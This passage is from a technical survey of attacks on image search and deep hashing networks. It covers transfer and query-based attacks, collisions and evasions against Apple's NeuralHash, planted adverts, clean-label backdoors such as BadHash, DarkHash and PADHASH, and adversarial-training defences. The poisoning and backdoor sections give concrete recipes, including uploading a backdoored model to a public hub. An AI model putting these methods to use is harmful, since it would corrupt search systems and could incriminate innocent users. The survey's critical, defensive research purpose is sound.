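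The main reason for the gap is the retrieval threshold. Xiao and Wang's engine returns only pictures whose codes differ from the query's in at most 5 bits, and they count an attack as successful if it retrieves at least 10 pictures of the target category. Such an engine can return nothing, whereas a classifier has to give every picture a label, so with 100 labels even a random answer would be the target 1% of the time.

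Most of the code space is empty in this sense. With 64-bit codes, only about 8.3 million of the 2⁶⁴ possible codes lie within 5 bits of a given code, so a random code has about one chance in 2.2 trillion of being close enough. An altered picture's code is not random, but it still fails if it differs from the target's code in just 6 of the 64 bits.

The attacker also cannot reuse a code from one network on another, because separately trained networks assign their bits differently and give the target picture unrelated codes. The altered picture has to resemble the target closely enough that the second network gives both nearly the same code. Xiao and Wang add that hashing networks learn from randomly chosen pairs of pictures, which probably makes two networks differ more.

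Some engines have no such threshold and always show a fixed number of the nearest pictures, such as 50, however far away they are. These engines have no empty regions, so an altered picture only has to be closer to the target category than to anything else. Xiao and Wang call their threshold strict and expect a looser one to raise the transfer rate.

### Pairs that are already close

Attacks transfer much more often for some pairs of picture and target than for others. Xiao and Wang call a pair vulnerable if its two codes on the surrogate differ in more than 5 but at most 18 bits. At 5 bits or fewer, the unaltered picture would already retrieve the target.

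Most of the successful transfers started from a distance of 10 to 20 bits. In the unseen network, the altered picture was on average about 16 bits from its target for vulnerable pairs and about 25 bits for ordinary pairs. Both averages are well above the 5-bit threshold, so most attacks fail for both kinds of pair, but more of the vulnerable pairs end up below it.

The attacker can measure these distances on the surrogate before altering anything, which is useful if they don't mind which searches return the picture. Xiao and Wang had in mind an advertiser who plants pictures in the gallery. Hamming distance is symmetric, so if a search with the altered picture returns pictures of handbags, searches with those pictures return the altered one too. An attacker who needs one particular picture to match one particular target can't choose among targets in this way.

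### Requiring noisy copies to succeed

Xiao and Wang also looked for a way to predict which altered pictures would transfer, using only the surrogate. They proposed that an altered picture is more likely to work on another network if it sits well inside the region of pictures that retrieve the target, rather than at its edge. They tested this by adding random noise to altered pictures and checking whether the noisy pictures still retrieved the target.

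Their attack makes this tolerance part of the goal. With x′ as the altered picture, x_t as the target, r as random noise and D as the Hamming distance on the surrogate, it minimises

D(x′, x_t) subject to: average of D(x′ + r, x_t) ≤ 5.

Noisy copies of the picture must also retrieve the target. The attack enforces this with a penalty equal to λ times the amount by which the average over noisy copies exceeds 5. It alternates between a PGD step on the pixels and an update of λ, which grows as long as the noisy copies fail to retrieve the target. The average covers every possible noise pattern, so the attack estimates it from a few samples, and even one per step worked well. Xiao and Wang run the attack at several noise strengths and keep the picture that tolerates the most noise.

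They tested it on hashing versions of six networks, using each in turn as the surrogate for the other five. The table gives the average success rate (in percent) on unseen networks.

| Method | Vulnerable pairs | Ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Matching intermediate features | 9.22 | 0.22 |
| PGD | 11.05 | 0.52 |
| PGD with random changes of the input | 11.33 | 0.55 |
| The same with momentum | 11.61 | 0.87 |
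| Noise-tolerant attack | 16.85 | 1.82 |

The noise-tolerant attack nearly always succeeded on the surrogates themselves, except with ordinary pairs on two networks, where it succeeded 79% and 91% of the time. On an unseen network, an attacker fails about five times out of six even after choosing a favourable pair, and about 98% of the time with an ordinary pair.

The averages also hide large differences between networks. For vulnerable pairs, the success rate ranged from 4.7% to 32%. DenseNet161 was both the best surrogate and the hardest target. Pictures made on it succeeded against the other networks in 23% of cases, while pictures made on the others succeeded against it in 7%. For ordinary pairs, half of the successes came from one surrogate, ResNet152, and without it the average falls to 1.1%.

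The perturbation budget was 32 levels, four times what Bai and colleagues allowed in their white-box attack on hash codes. A change that large is often visible, and the transfer rates would probably be lower at 8 levels.

It is also unclear how well noise tolerance predicts transfer. With the same budget, 70% of the pictures made with momentum still worked on the surrogate after noise of up to 64 levels was added, compared with 12% of those made with plain PGD. Yet the two methods transferred almost equally well for vulnerable pairs. Noise tolerance probably helps, but some of the improvement may come from other parts of the attack, such as running it several times and keeping the best result.

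Later work has tried to raise the transfer rate with image generators. *Targeted Transferable Attack against Deep Hashing Retrieval* (2023) trains a generative adversarial network and refines the anchor code step by step. In *HUANG*, Huang and Shen (2025) use a diffusion model, which builds pictures by removing noise, and alternate this denoising with adding the perturbation. They report better targeted black-box results than earlier attacks.

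Targeted attacks can completely fail to transfer between models outside hashing too. *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) attacked systems that search scanned documents for pages that answer a written question. When the attacker had full knowledge of a model, the altered page always ranked first for the chosen question, but pages altered using one model never succeeded against another.

### Learning from the engine's result lists

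An attacker can submit an altered picture, look at the results and adjust the picture, instead of relying on transfer alone. The QAIR attack by Li and colleagues does this to remove all of the original top 16 results.

Because a yes-or-no test of success gives too little guidance, Li and colleagues use a loss that falls gradually. They take the K original results and give the one at rank i the weight

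w_i = (2^(K−i) − 1) / S,

where S makes the weights add up to 1. For K = 4, the weights are 0.64, 0.27, 0.09 and 0. If an original result moves from rank i to rank j in the new list, it adds w_i × w_j to the loss, and if it has disappeared it adds nothing. Suppose the original results are A, B, C and D, and other letters stand for new pictures.

| New results | Share of original results left | Loss |
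|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 100% | 0.49 |
| A, W, X, Y | 25% | 0.40 |
| W, X, A, Y | 25% | 0.06 |
| C, W, X, Y | 25% | 0.06 |
| W, X, Y, Z | 0% | 0 |

A count of the remaining results would be the same for the three middle rows. The weighted loss rewards the attacker for pushing A from first place to third, a sign that the query is moving away from A. With K = 16, the top result carries half the weight.

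The last place has a weight of zero, so the list W, X, Y, D also has a loss of zero even though it still contains D. Near the end of an attack, the loss may therefore give no guidance while a few of the original results remain.

The attacker still has to find out which change to the pixels lowers this loss. Trying random directions is slow because a picture has so many pixels, so QAIR takes its directions from a surrogate. Li and colleagues train the surrogate on the engine's own rankings:

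1. They submit an arbitrary picture and receive 1,000 results.
2. They pick 10 of the results, evenly spaced down the list, and submit each of them.
3. They do the same with the new lists for two more rounds. This makes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 requests.
4. They train a 50-layer network with the triplet loss, so that a picture the engine ranked higher ends up closer to the submitted picture than one it ranked lower.

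This requires no labels or knowledge of the engine's training data, but it does require long result lists. JD's image search returns only 50 results per request and allows 500 requests a day, so collection would take three days there, and the rankings would be much shorter.

Each round of the attack takes two requests. The attacker uses the surrogate to find a direction u that moves the picture's descriptor away from those of the original results, giving the top results the most weight. The attacker submits the current picture and a copy nudged along u, and compares the two losses. If the nudge lowered the loss, the attacker moves the picture a step along u, and if it raised the loss, a step the other way. An unchanged loss doesn't show which way to step, so the attacker doubles the size of the next nudge. The picture stays within a budget of 13 levels throughout.

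### Where QAIR's success comes from

Li and colleagues tested the attack on the bird photographs of CUB-200, Stanford Online Products, and In-Shop, a set of about 55,000 photos of clothes. They limited each attack to 200 requests. The next table shows the success rates of the full attack and simpler versions, with the average number of requests per picture in brackets.

| Source of directions | Loss | CUB-200 | Online Products | In-Shop |
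|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | share left | 1% (199) | 48% (113) | 31% (147) |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | share left | 32% (152) | 81% (60) | 78% (65) |
| Surrogate trained on the engine's rankings | share left | 37% (142) | 84% (51) | 84% (50) |
| Surrogate trained on the engine's rankings | weighted by rank | 69% (93) | 90% (35) | 92% (35) |

Most of the improvement over random directions comes from having any surrogate at all. A network that anyone can download raised the success rate by 31 to 47 points. Training a surrogate on the engine's rankings added only 2 to 6 points. Weighting the loss by rank then made a large difference on the bird collection and a smaller one on the other two.

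The averages leave out the 1,111 requests used to train the surrogate. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can spread these over many pictures, which adds only about one request per picture for 1,000 pictures. In their own tests, they attacked 100 bird pictures and 250 from each of the other collections, so the full average was about 104 requests per bird picture and 40 per product picture. Someone who wants to alter a single product picture would need over 1,100 requests, nearly all of them for a few extra points of success, so the downloaded network would be the better choice.

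General-purpose attacks that use only a yes-or-no answer did much worse within the same perturbation budget. They start from a heavily changed picture that already succeeds and gradually reduce the change. With up to 10,000 requests, three of them succeeded on at most 4% of the bird pictures and 29% to 42% of the product pictures. They could remove the original results, but usually only with a change of more than 13 levels. One of them did reach 95% on In-Shop, slightly more than QAIR, but needed about 3,000 requests per picture.

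If the attacker only wants wrong results, feedback from the engine helps less than these comparisons suggest. On CUB-200, a transfer attack with momentum, which uses no feedback, lowered Recall@1 from 0.61 to 0.20, and QAIR lowered it to 0.16. Recall@32 was nearly the same after both attacks, at 0.75 and 0.76. Unlike recall, the success rate does not depend on what the new pictures show.

Success rate and Recall@1 can give different impressions of an attack. Li and colleagues used QAIR to attack eight models on CUB-200. It succeeded on 64% to 72% of pictures for seven of the models but only 27% for the eighth. Yet Recall@1 on the eighth model fell from 0.66 to 0.12, about as much as it did on the others. Presumably one or two of the original results often stayed in the top 16 while the first result was a different kind of bird.

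Allowing more requests helped little. When Li and colleagues raised the limit from 200 to 1,000, success on the birds rose only from 69% to 73%, while the average number of requests used rose from 93 to 315. They suggest that this is because the surrogate is fixed, so if its directions don't suit a picture, more tries along similar directions don't help.

### How much the Bing test shows

QAIR's best-known result comes from an attack on Bing Visual Search. Li and colleagues report a 98% success rate on 1,000 random ImageNet pictures, with an average of 33 requests. This test differed from their laboratory tests in several ways that affect how to interpret the result.

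An attack succeeded if none of the original top 100 results remained in the new top 100. Li and colleagues chose 100 instead of 16 because Bing has thousands of similar pictures for a typical query, and they wanted to push the query far enough away. The new results didn't have to be wrong, so a search with a photo of a beagle could return 100 other beagle photos and still count as a success. Li and colleagues show examples in which the new results are plainly unrelated to the query and one in which they are still relevant, but they don't report how often each happens.

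The budget was 0.1, or about 26 levels, twice that of the laboratory tests. The 33 requests are the full count, because Li and colleagues used a standard 50-layer ImageNet network as the surrogate instead of training one on Bing's rankings. The attack therefore takes fewer requests in practice, but nobody tested the 1,111-request method on Bing. The test pictures also came from ImageNet, so they were the kind most like the surrogate's training data. Holiday photos or product pictures might be harder to attack.

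The biggest gap is the lack of a control. Li and colleagues do not report what happens when they add random noise of 26 levels to the same pictures, or when they submit an unaltered picture twice. Noise alone may displace many results in such a crowded gallery. In their laboratory tests, random directions combined with feedback worked for 48% of the products at half the budget. Ordinary edits can also be a problem for these engines. *Robustness of Reverse Image Search Engines in the Era of AI-generated Media* (2025) lists post-processing among the growing challenges to their robustness. Noise is unlikely to clear all 100 places for 98% of pictures, but without the control we cannot tell how much of the effect is due to the attack.

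Nobody appears to have repeated the test on a current engine. Li and colleagues warned that some of their altered pictures might stop working within days because Bing changes often. They chose Bing because it was the only image search they could query automatically. But Microsoft retired its public Bing Search APIs, which let programs send searches, on 11 August 2025. According to Archivarix's *Bing Visual Search*, the website still accepts uploads, but only from a person using a browser.

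Newer evidence that commercial engines remain vulnerable comes from transfer attacks. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used CLIP as the only surrogate and submitted altered pictures by hand. Its "general" success rate was 53% on Google and around 70% on the shopping sites Taobao and JD. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) altered a photo of Donald Trump to match Elon Musk in public CLIP models, and Google's image search returned results about Musk. A similarly altered photo of the murderer Ted Bundy brought up only generic results on Google, Yandex and Bing.

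The Musk example is a targeted attack that transferred to a commercial engine, so the poor transfer rates between hashing networks do not hold for every engine and surrogate. But these are single examples, so they don't show how often such an attack succeeds. Neither paper measures what QAIR measured, and the earlier tests of universal perturbations on Google and product reordering on JD had other goals. QAIR's 98% therefore describes one version of Bing around 2020, under a lenient definition of a wrong result.

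### Other attacks that use requests

A second group, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), developed a similar attack, *DAIR*, at about the same time. Like QAIR, it tries to replace all of the top results, smooths the yes-or-no answer into a gradual score, and takes guidance from a surrogate. The group attacked Bing Visual Search and the face search of Face++, a Chinese company, and needed several hundred requests. That is around ten times as many as QAIR needed on Bing, but the two attacks had different limits on distortion, so the request counts can't be used to judge which is more efficient. In the group's Bing example, a search with an altered photo of a wardrobe returns carpets, so the results are wrong and not just different.

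Xiao and Wang used queries to mount both targeted and untargeted attacks on hashing-based search engines. They adapted an existing attack on classifiers that makes random changes to an image and keeps those that help. That attack needs a probability for each label, which a search engine doesn't provide, so they labeled the returned images with a separate classifier and used each label's share of the results as its probability.

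On 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three networks, the untargeted attack succeeded in 98% to 99.9% of cases, even with a budget of 8 levels. This attack counted as successful when fewer than 10 pictures from the original category remained in the results, so an empty result list also counted. The targeted attack succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases, compared with 1.82% for transfer alone on ordinary pairs, and a larger budget did not help.

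The empty regions of the code space explain both results. An untargeted attack only needs to move the query away from its own category, and almost any large move does that. In a targeted attack, the query usually lands on a code with no pictures nearby before it reaches the target. The engine then returns nothing for the picture or for any small change to it, so the attacker cannot tell which change leads towards the target.

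When Zhou and colleagues reordered products on JD, they got better feedback because the chosen products were already among the 50 results. An attacker could also start from a picture of the target category and gradually change it towards the intended picture, so that the engine always returns something. *Visual Inception* (2026) adapts this type of attack to the image memory of a shopping assistant, and its only feedback is whether the assistant retrieved the altered picture. Such attacks usually need many requests, as the comparison with QAIR showed.

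An attacker who alters stored pictures instead of queries can also use requests. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) includes a variant in which the attacker refines a picture by repeatedly sending it to the engine's embedding model.

### NeuralHash, a hashing network on users' devices

Apple's NeuralHash is the best-studied case of a learned hash that a company planned to use at scale. In 2021, Apple announced that its devices would compute a hash of each photo being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage, and compare it with the hashes of known child sexual abuse material. A small network turns the photo into 128 numbers, and a fixed matrix converts these into a 96-bit hash. Each bit records which side of a plane the 128 numbers lie on.

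This requires the network to be on the device too. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted it from a Mac and rebuilt it. When they compared their copy with a separately extracted one on 100,000 pictures, only one bit of one hash differed. Attacks on the model were therefore white-box, even though Apple had not published it, and the difficulties with transfer and requests did not apply.

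A false match occurs when a harmless picture gets the same hash as one in the database. Struppek and colleagues used 20,580 dog photos as a stand-in database and altered 10,000 other harmless pictures to produce false matches. They succeeded with 90.81% of the pictures, matching all 96 bits of a database hash. Most of the changes were hard to notice, though some left visible patches of colour. The altered pictures averaged 0.96 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Matching a particular hash would probably be harder, because each picture in this test could match any of the 20,580.

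A missed match occurs when a picture in the database gets a different hash after an alteration. Struppek and colleagues changed the hashes of all 10,000 test pictures. They counted a hash as changed if even one bit differed, so the importance of this result depends on whether a system requires an exact match or tolerates a few different bits. The largest change to any pixel in a picture averaged about half a brightness level, which rounding could erase when someone saves the picture. But tolerating a few different bits would not have made a system safe, because Struppek and colleagues could also change more than half of the bits in every picture's hash. The altered pictures then had an average similarity of 0.96 to the originals, the same as for the false matches.

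Everyday edits, made without knowledge of the network, also changed the hash. Averaged over 1.28 million pictures, the share of bits that changed ranged from about 2% for moderate compression to more than a third for some other edits.

False matches worried critics more than missed ones because they could harm innocent people. Struppek and colleagues describe how someone could send altered pictures to a person's device to incriminate them, or spread so many that the people checking matches could not keep up. A government could also add hashes of political pictures to the database to find out who has them. The cryptographer Matthew Green had given a similar warning about planted pictures soon after the announcement, according to DW's *Apple delays rollout of iPhone child abuse scanning tool*.

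A company could make false matches less useful by computing a second hash on its servers, with a network that attackers can't obtain. A picture altered to match on the device would then have to match on the second network too, and targeted attacks tend to fail against unseen networks. Struppek and colleagues mention this remedy, but object that the company would have to be able to read the pictures, which undermines the privacy argument for checking them on the device. They expect that adversarial training could make the hash more robust, though not fully secure, and conclude that companies should not install such systems on users' devices.

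Apple postponed the system's launch in September 2021 and cancelled it in December 2022, after what CNN's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* (2022) describes as a backlash over privacy. Apple gave no reasons at the time. Its director of user privacy and child safety, Erik Neuenschwander, explained the decision in a 2023 reply to a child safety group, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023).

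## Planting altered images in the database or the training data

Most of the attacks so far alter the query image, so the attacker must be the person searching or must intercept someone else's search. An attacker who alters a stored image doesn't need access to the query. The victim submits an ordinary photo, so inspecting queries for perturbations doesn't detect the attack.

Getting a picture into the gallery can be easy. Xiao and Wang point out that search engines collect pictures automatically from the web and may also keep the ones that users submit as queries, so an attacker can post a picture online or search with it. *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) considers a picture-hosting site that alters its own collection and waits for an engine to index it. To influence a few chosen searches, the site needs to alter only some of the matching pictures,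 which may be a tiny part of the gallery. *Towards Making a Trojan-horse Attack on Text-to-Image Retrieval* (2022) puts the altered pixels in a QR code on an advertising picture, where an odd pattern looks normal.

A planted picture can also appear in many people's searches, whereas an altered query affects only one search. Requests to an engine may be limited or cost money, but an attacker can use a surrogate model to make thousands of pictures and wait for searches to match some of them. However, the attacker cannot control what people search for.

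### Searching in both directions

Researchers usually test an altered picture by searching with it. Xiao and Wang argue that the same test also covers planted pictures, because Hamming distance is symmetric. An engine with a fixed threshold T returns picture B for query A if

d(A, B) ≤ T.

Since d(A, B) = d(B, A), this is also the condition for returning A when someone searches with B. The same argument applies to descriptors that an engine compares by distance or inner product.

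However, it covers only the stored pictures that the altered picture retrieved. Xiao and Wang's test of success requires only 10 pictures of the target category. An ImageNet category has about 1,300 training pictures, so a planted picture that passes the test might appear in fewer than 1% of searches with them. Users also search with new photos, which have their own codes. If the codes of the planted picture and the user's photo each differ from a stored picture's code in 5 bits, they can differ from each other in as many as 10, and an engine with a threshold of 5 would then not return the planted picture. The planted picture probably appears more often than this worst case implies, because pictures of one category tend to have similar codes.

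### Advertising for free

Xiao and Wang tried the idea on adverts, which belong to none of the 100 ImageNet categories the hashing networks had learned. They used the surrogate to find the categories whose codes were closest to each advert's, then altered the advert with their noise-tolerant attack.

One strategy was to take several pictures from the closest category and make one altered copy of the advert for each. The other was to take one picture from each of the few closest categories, so that the advert would appear in more varied searches.

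Some of the closest categories made visual sense. Xiao and Wang found that an advert for beer or soda was closest to "lotion", probably because most lotion pictures show bottles. A drinks advert with a dog was closest to a breed of spaniel, and a handbag advert showing someone lying down was closest to "studio couch". Other matches looked random, such as a phone advert paired with leopards and clogs, and these categories were harder to attack.

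Xiao and Wang describe the case study's success rates as high, but they chose each advert's audience by how easy it was to reach. A drinks company would rather reach people searching for drinks than people searching for lotion. If the audience it wants is not already close to its advert, it faces the transfer rates of ordinary pairs, which averaged about 2% on unseen networks.

### Why the argument fails for lists of fixed length

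Many engines show the K nearest pictures instead of using a distance threshold. The distance between two pictures is still the same in both directions, but they can rank differently in each other's results because each has different pictures near it.

Suppose a gallery contains four handbag photos, B, C, D and E, and an attacker has altered an advert to match B. The Hamming distances are as follows.

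| | B | C | D | E | Advert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Distance from the advert | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

With a threshold of 5, a search with the advert returns B and C. A search with B returns the advert and all four handbags, so the symmetry argument holds.

Now suppose the engine shows only the three nearest pictures. Searching with the advert before planting it can then suggest that the attack works when it doesn't. The attacker gets B, C and either D or E, all of them handbags. But a user who searches with B gets the same three pictures, and the advert comes fifth. To be sure of appearing in the results, the advert would have to be within one bit of B.

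A planted picture must therefore be closer to the query than nearly all the genuine ones, which gets harder as the gallery grows. If 200 handbags lie within 2 bits of the query and the engine shows 50 results, an advert 4 bits away does not appear. An engine that returns every image within a threshold distance probably still sorts them by distance, so it would list the advert below all 200 handbags.

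High scores for altered queries are thus weak evidence about planted pictures. Bai and colleagues reached a t-MAP of 77.8% with 32-bit codes when they used altered pictures to search for a target category, but this does not show that searches from that category would find the altered pictures.

Fixed-length result lists can also help the attacker, because they are never empty. If a user searches for something rare and the nearest genuine picture is 20 bits away, a planted picture 16 bits away comes first. Xiao and Wang measured an average distance of about 16 bits on unseen networks for their more vulnerable pairs.

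An attacker with access to the network could make a planted picture more likely to rank high in a crowded gallery by aiming for the anchor code instead of one picture's code. In the earlier example, three reference pictures differed from each other in two bits and from the anchor code in one. A planted picture with the anchor code would rank second in a search with any of the three, ahead of the other two genuine pictures. The candidate attack on product search accounts for competing pictures through a loss that compares the planted picture with every other picture in the gallery. Some planted pictures, called hubs, rank near the top for a wide range of searches, as *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) showed for text queries.

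### Changing the model instead of the gallery

A picture planted in the database leaves the network unchanged, so the owner can end the attack by deleting it. But owners also train their networks on collected pictures, and retrain them as the gallery grows. In data poisoning, an attacker alters some of these training pictures, which can change the codes the network later gives to other pictures. Deleting the altered pictures after training doesn't undo the damage, because they have already affected the network's weights.

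An advert planted in the database appears in the victim's search results, while a network trained on poisoned data returns unaltered pictures of the wrong kind.

Many poisoning attacks create a backdoor, so that the network behaves normally until a query contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. An attacker could do this by adding the trigger to pictures of many kinds and labelling them all "yurt", but anyone checking the labels would notice. A clean-label attack alters only pictures of yurts, so the labels are correct.

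Researchers have published four main attacks of this kind on deep hashing. *Backdoor Attack on Hash-based Image Retrieval via Clean-label Data Poisoning* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2021) uses a visible patch as the trigger, and *BadHash* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a faint pattern that differs from picture to picture. *DarkHash* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts a backdoor into a finished model without its training data. PADHASH, the attack in *Clean Image May be Dangerous* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), needs no trigger.

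| | What the attacker controls | Trigger on the query | Training data altered | Success | Change in mAP for clean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Some training pictures | Visible patch | 0.6% | t-MAP of 51–93% | −0.6 to +1.4 points |
| BadHash | Some training pictures | Faint pattern | 0.5% | 83–95% of queries | −6.0 to −0.6 points |
| DarkHash | The finished model | Visible patch | None | t-MAP of 42–100% | −7.7 points on average at 16 bits, −2.4 at 64 bits |
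| PADHASH | Some training pictures | None | 0.05–0.25% | 39–90% of chosen pictures | −0.3 to +0.6 points |

The success figures use different measures, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. The BadHash figures come from two later papers with different datasets and settings. Li and colleagues measured its success rate. Zhou and colleagues, some of whom also worked on BadHash, measured the change in mAP. The changes in mAP for DarkHash are averages over 20 models for each code length, all trained with the hashing method CSQ.

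### Making the network notice the trigger

Clean labels make a backdoor harder to create, because a network trained on correctly labelled yurt pictures with a patch in the corner can learn to recognise the yurts themselves and ignore the patch.

Gao and colleagues therefore make the yurt images harder to learn from. They could perturb each poisoned image so that its hash code moves away from the original, as an untargeted attack does, but they found that the perturbed yurt images tend to move together and stay close to one another. The network can then still learn what they have in common without using the patch.

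Their "confusing perturbations" also push the poisoned pictures apart. They maximise

λ × (average distance between poisoned pictures) + (1 − λ) × (average distance from original codes),

with λ = 0.8 and a budget of 8 brightness levels. The patch is then the most reliable thing the poisoned pictures share, and the network has to rely on it to give them all similar codes. The patch is 24 pixels wide and is itself the product of an optimisation that pulls pictures towards the anchor code of the target category.

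They altered 60 of about 10,000 training pictures. The next table gives t-MAP in percent for 32-bit codes.

| | ImageNet | Places365 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on clean pictures | 8.5 | 15.6 | 34.7 |
| Patch only | 43.3 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| Patch and ordinary perturbations | 41.0 | 76.3 | 61.4 |
| Patch and confusing perturbations | 53.7 | 84.4 | 63.1 |

Pushing the pictures apart helped on all three collections, but by less than 2 points on MS-COCO. On Places365, a collection of scene pictures, most of the gain over the patch alone came from the ordinary perturbations. The attacker also has to know the network's architecture, but doesn't need to know its weights or how to interfere with its training.

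### A trigger that nobody can see

A visible patch may alert someone who looks at the query or the training data, so BadHash uses a generative network to add a faint pattern that depends on the picture. For example, the generator receives a picture of a yurt and features of another category, and produces a picture that still looks like the yurt but has a hash code close to the centre of the other category. The picture keeps the label "yurt", so the hashing network learns to link the added pattern with yurts.

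Hu and colleagues explain why backdoors designed for classifiers work poorly in retrieval. Pictures with the trigger can form a separate cluster in the network's feature space, and a classifier will still give them the label the attacker wants if that cluster is on the right side of a decision boundary. In retrieval, their codes have to be close to those of genuine yurt pictures, or the search won't return yurts.

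Li and colleagues retested BadHash on 100 ImageNet categories with two hashing methods, CSQ and DPN. When they altered 0.05% of the training pictures, the attack succeeded for 1% of queries with CSQ and 20% with DPN. At 0.5%, the rates were 83% and 95%. So BadHash seems to need several hundred altered pictures in a training set of 130,000. But they also changed the labels of the altered pictures, which BadHash is designed to avoid, so the result does not show how many pictures the clean-label version needs.

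### Poisoning a model after training

DarkHash targets people who download a trained model instead of building their own. The attacker takes a good published model, adds a backdoor and uploads the altered version to a site such as Hugging Face.

The attacker needs pictures for this but not the original ones. Zhou and colleagues used 2,000 unrelated pictures and put a patch on 200 of them. They froze the model's convolutional layers and retrained only the later ones, with a loss that has three parts:

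- The codes of pictures without the patch should stay as they were in the original model.
- Pictures with the patch should move towards the average code of one category in the attacker's own collection.
- Their neighbours among the patched pictures should move there too, so that the whole result list changes and not just the first result.

The attacker doesn't know the categories in the victim's gallery, so can't choose which one DarkHash's backdoor will return. Zhou and colleagues ran 100 test searches, checked which category the first results belonged to, and used it as the target label. The average t-MAP of 80% over 120 settings therefore measures how consistently the patched queries return one category. An attacker who needed a particular category would have to be lucky or try several versions, which makes DarkHash less of a threat than its t-MAP suggests.

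For the same reason, DarkHash's small lead over the other attacks means little. On Pascal VOC, a collection with 20 kinds of object, it scored 1 to 4 points higher than the better of two other attacks, BadHash and one by Gao and colleagues. At least one entry in that comparison is probably wrong, because the attack by Gao and colleagues has the same pair of scores, 62.48 and 86.37, for two different hashing methods.

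The damage to ordinary searches was sometimes large enough for a user to notice. With 16-bit CSQ codes on ImageNet, one network's mAP fell from 74 to 46, but with 64-bit codes the losses were usually a few points. Random noise could replace the 2,000 pictures, but t-MAP on Pascal VOC was then only 43% to 61%, and one model's mAP for clean queries fell from 72 to 50. Zhou and colleagues report that the backdoor survived five standard defences, including retraining on clean data and removing parts of the network.

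### Poisoning without a trigger

The backdoor attacks require an altered query, but PADHASH makes one particular unaltered picture return the wrong results. For example, the attacker might choose a photo of a dog that many people are likely to search with and make it return violent pictures.

The simplest way would be to add the dog photo to the training data with the label "violence", but the attacker can't change labels. PADHASH alters genuine violent pictures so that training on them has the same effect. Training changes the network's weights according to a gradient, and the attacker computes the gradient that the mislabelled dog photo would have produced, G_v. The attacker then perturbs n correctly labelled pictures until their average gradient, G_p, matches it, by minimising

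(1 − α)(1 − cos(G_v, G_p)) + α‖G_v − G_p‖ / (‖G_v‖‖G_p‖).

The first term compares the directions of the two gradients. An earlier attack on classifiers, Witches' Brew, used only this term. The second term also accounts for their size, and α balances the two terms.

To compute these gradients, the attacker trains a surrogate on pictures collected by querying the engine. In the main tests, these pictures made up 10% or 20% of the real training set, and the surrogate had the same architecture as the target. Li and colleagues altered 100 pictures for Cifar-10, with a budget of 16 levels, and 65 for ImageNet, with a budget of 8. They counted an attack as successful when more than 30% of the first 40 results (at least 13 pictures) came from the target category. The table gives the success rates in percent when the attacker had 10% of the training set.

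| | No attack | Direction only | PADHASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQ, Cifar-10 | 1.9 | 32.2 | 38.6 |
| CSQ, ImageNet | 0.6 | 52.2 | 78.2 |
| DPN, Cifar-10 | 1.6 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| DPN, ImageNet | 1.6 | 79.5 | 82.6 |

The second term made a large difference only for CSQ on ImageNet. Increasing the stolen data to 20% of the training set improved PADHASH's success rate in three of the four cases, but lowered it from 78% to 66% for CSQ on ImageNet.

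The attack was weaker when the attacker didn't know the architecture. Li and colleagues used four networks together to make poisoned images, then tested the images on those four and two others. The success rate on the two others was 35% to 36% for ResNet34 and 16% to 20% for VGG11. When the attacker didn't know the hashing method either, the average success rate was 30%.

Because the chosen picture carries no perturbation, ordinary processing hardly affects the attack. On Cifar-10, JPEG compression changed the success rate from 69% to 65% for CSQ and from 76% to 77% for DPN. The model's overall accuracy also barely changes, so the owner is unlikely to notice the attack by checking it. But each set of poisoned pictures works for only one chosen picture, so the attacker has to guess before training which picture people will search with. A backdoor works on any picture that carries its trigger,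 but the attacker has to get the trigger into the query.

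## Training retrieval models to resist perturbations

Most of the attacks described so far work because a small change to the pixels moves a descriptor or hash code a long way. An engine's owner can try to train the network to be less sensitive to such changes. The usual method for classifiers is adversarial training, which uses PGD to search for the perturbation of each training picture that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the perturbed picture with its correct label. The first attempts to apply this method to retrieval failed.

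### Why the classifier recipe breaks down

Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* that a retrieval network's loss for a picture also depends on the pictures it is compared with, whereas a classifier's loss depends only on the picture and its label. Finding the worst case for a retrieval network would therefore mean perturbing the whole training set at once, which would take far too much computation.

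Perturbing one triplet at a time during training is computationally feasible, but it can cause embedding collapse, in which the network gives every picture the same descriptor. The network is then useless for search because every picture in the gallery is the same distance from the query. With a triplet loss that uses unsquared distances and a margin of 0.2, an attacker might push the matching picture out to a distance of 1.2 from the query and pull the wrong one in to 0.3, giving a loss of 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1. A collapsed network has a loss of 0.2 whatever the attacker does, because both distances are zero. Collapse is therefore an easy way to lower the loss early in training, when the network can't yet resist the perturbations.

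Zhou and colleagues, who devised the attacks that raise and lower chosen products in search rankings, found that the training loss diverged when they applied the classifier method directly. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, Zhou and Patel (2022) tested how hard training triplets can be before training fails, by perturbing triplets to match the difficulty of those picked by a stricter selection rule. Training collapsed in eight of the ten pairings where the target rule was harder on average than the starting rule.

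### Training against the largest shift

Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by training on a weaker attack. Raising or lowering a product's rank requires moving a descriptor a long way, whichever direction the attacker wants. Their embedding-shifted triplet (EST) defence therefore perturbs each of the three pictures to move its own descriptor as far as possible, and uses the altered pictures in the ordinary loss:

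loss = triplet(q + r_q, p + r_p, n + r_n), where each r maximises d(x + r, x).

Here q is the query, p the matching picture and n the wrong one. Training converges, and one defence covers all four ranking attacks.

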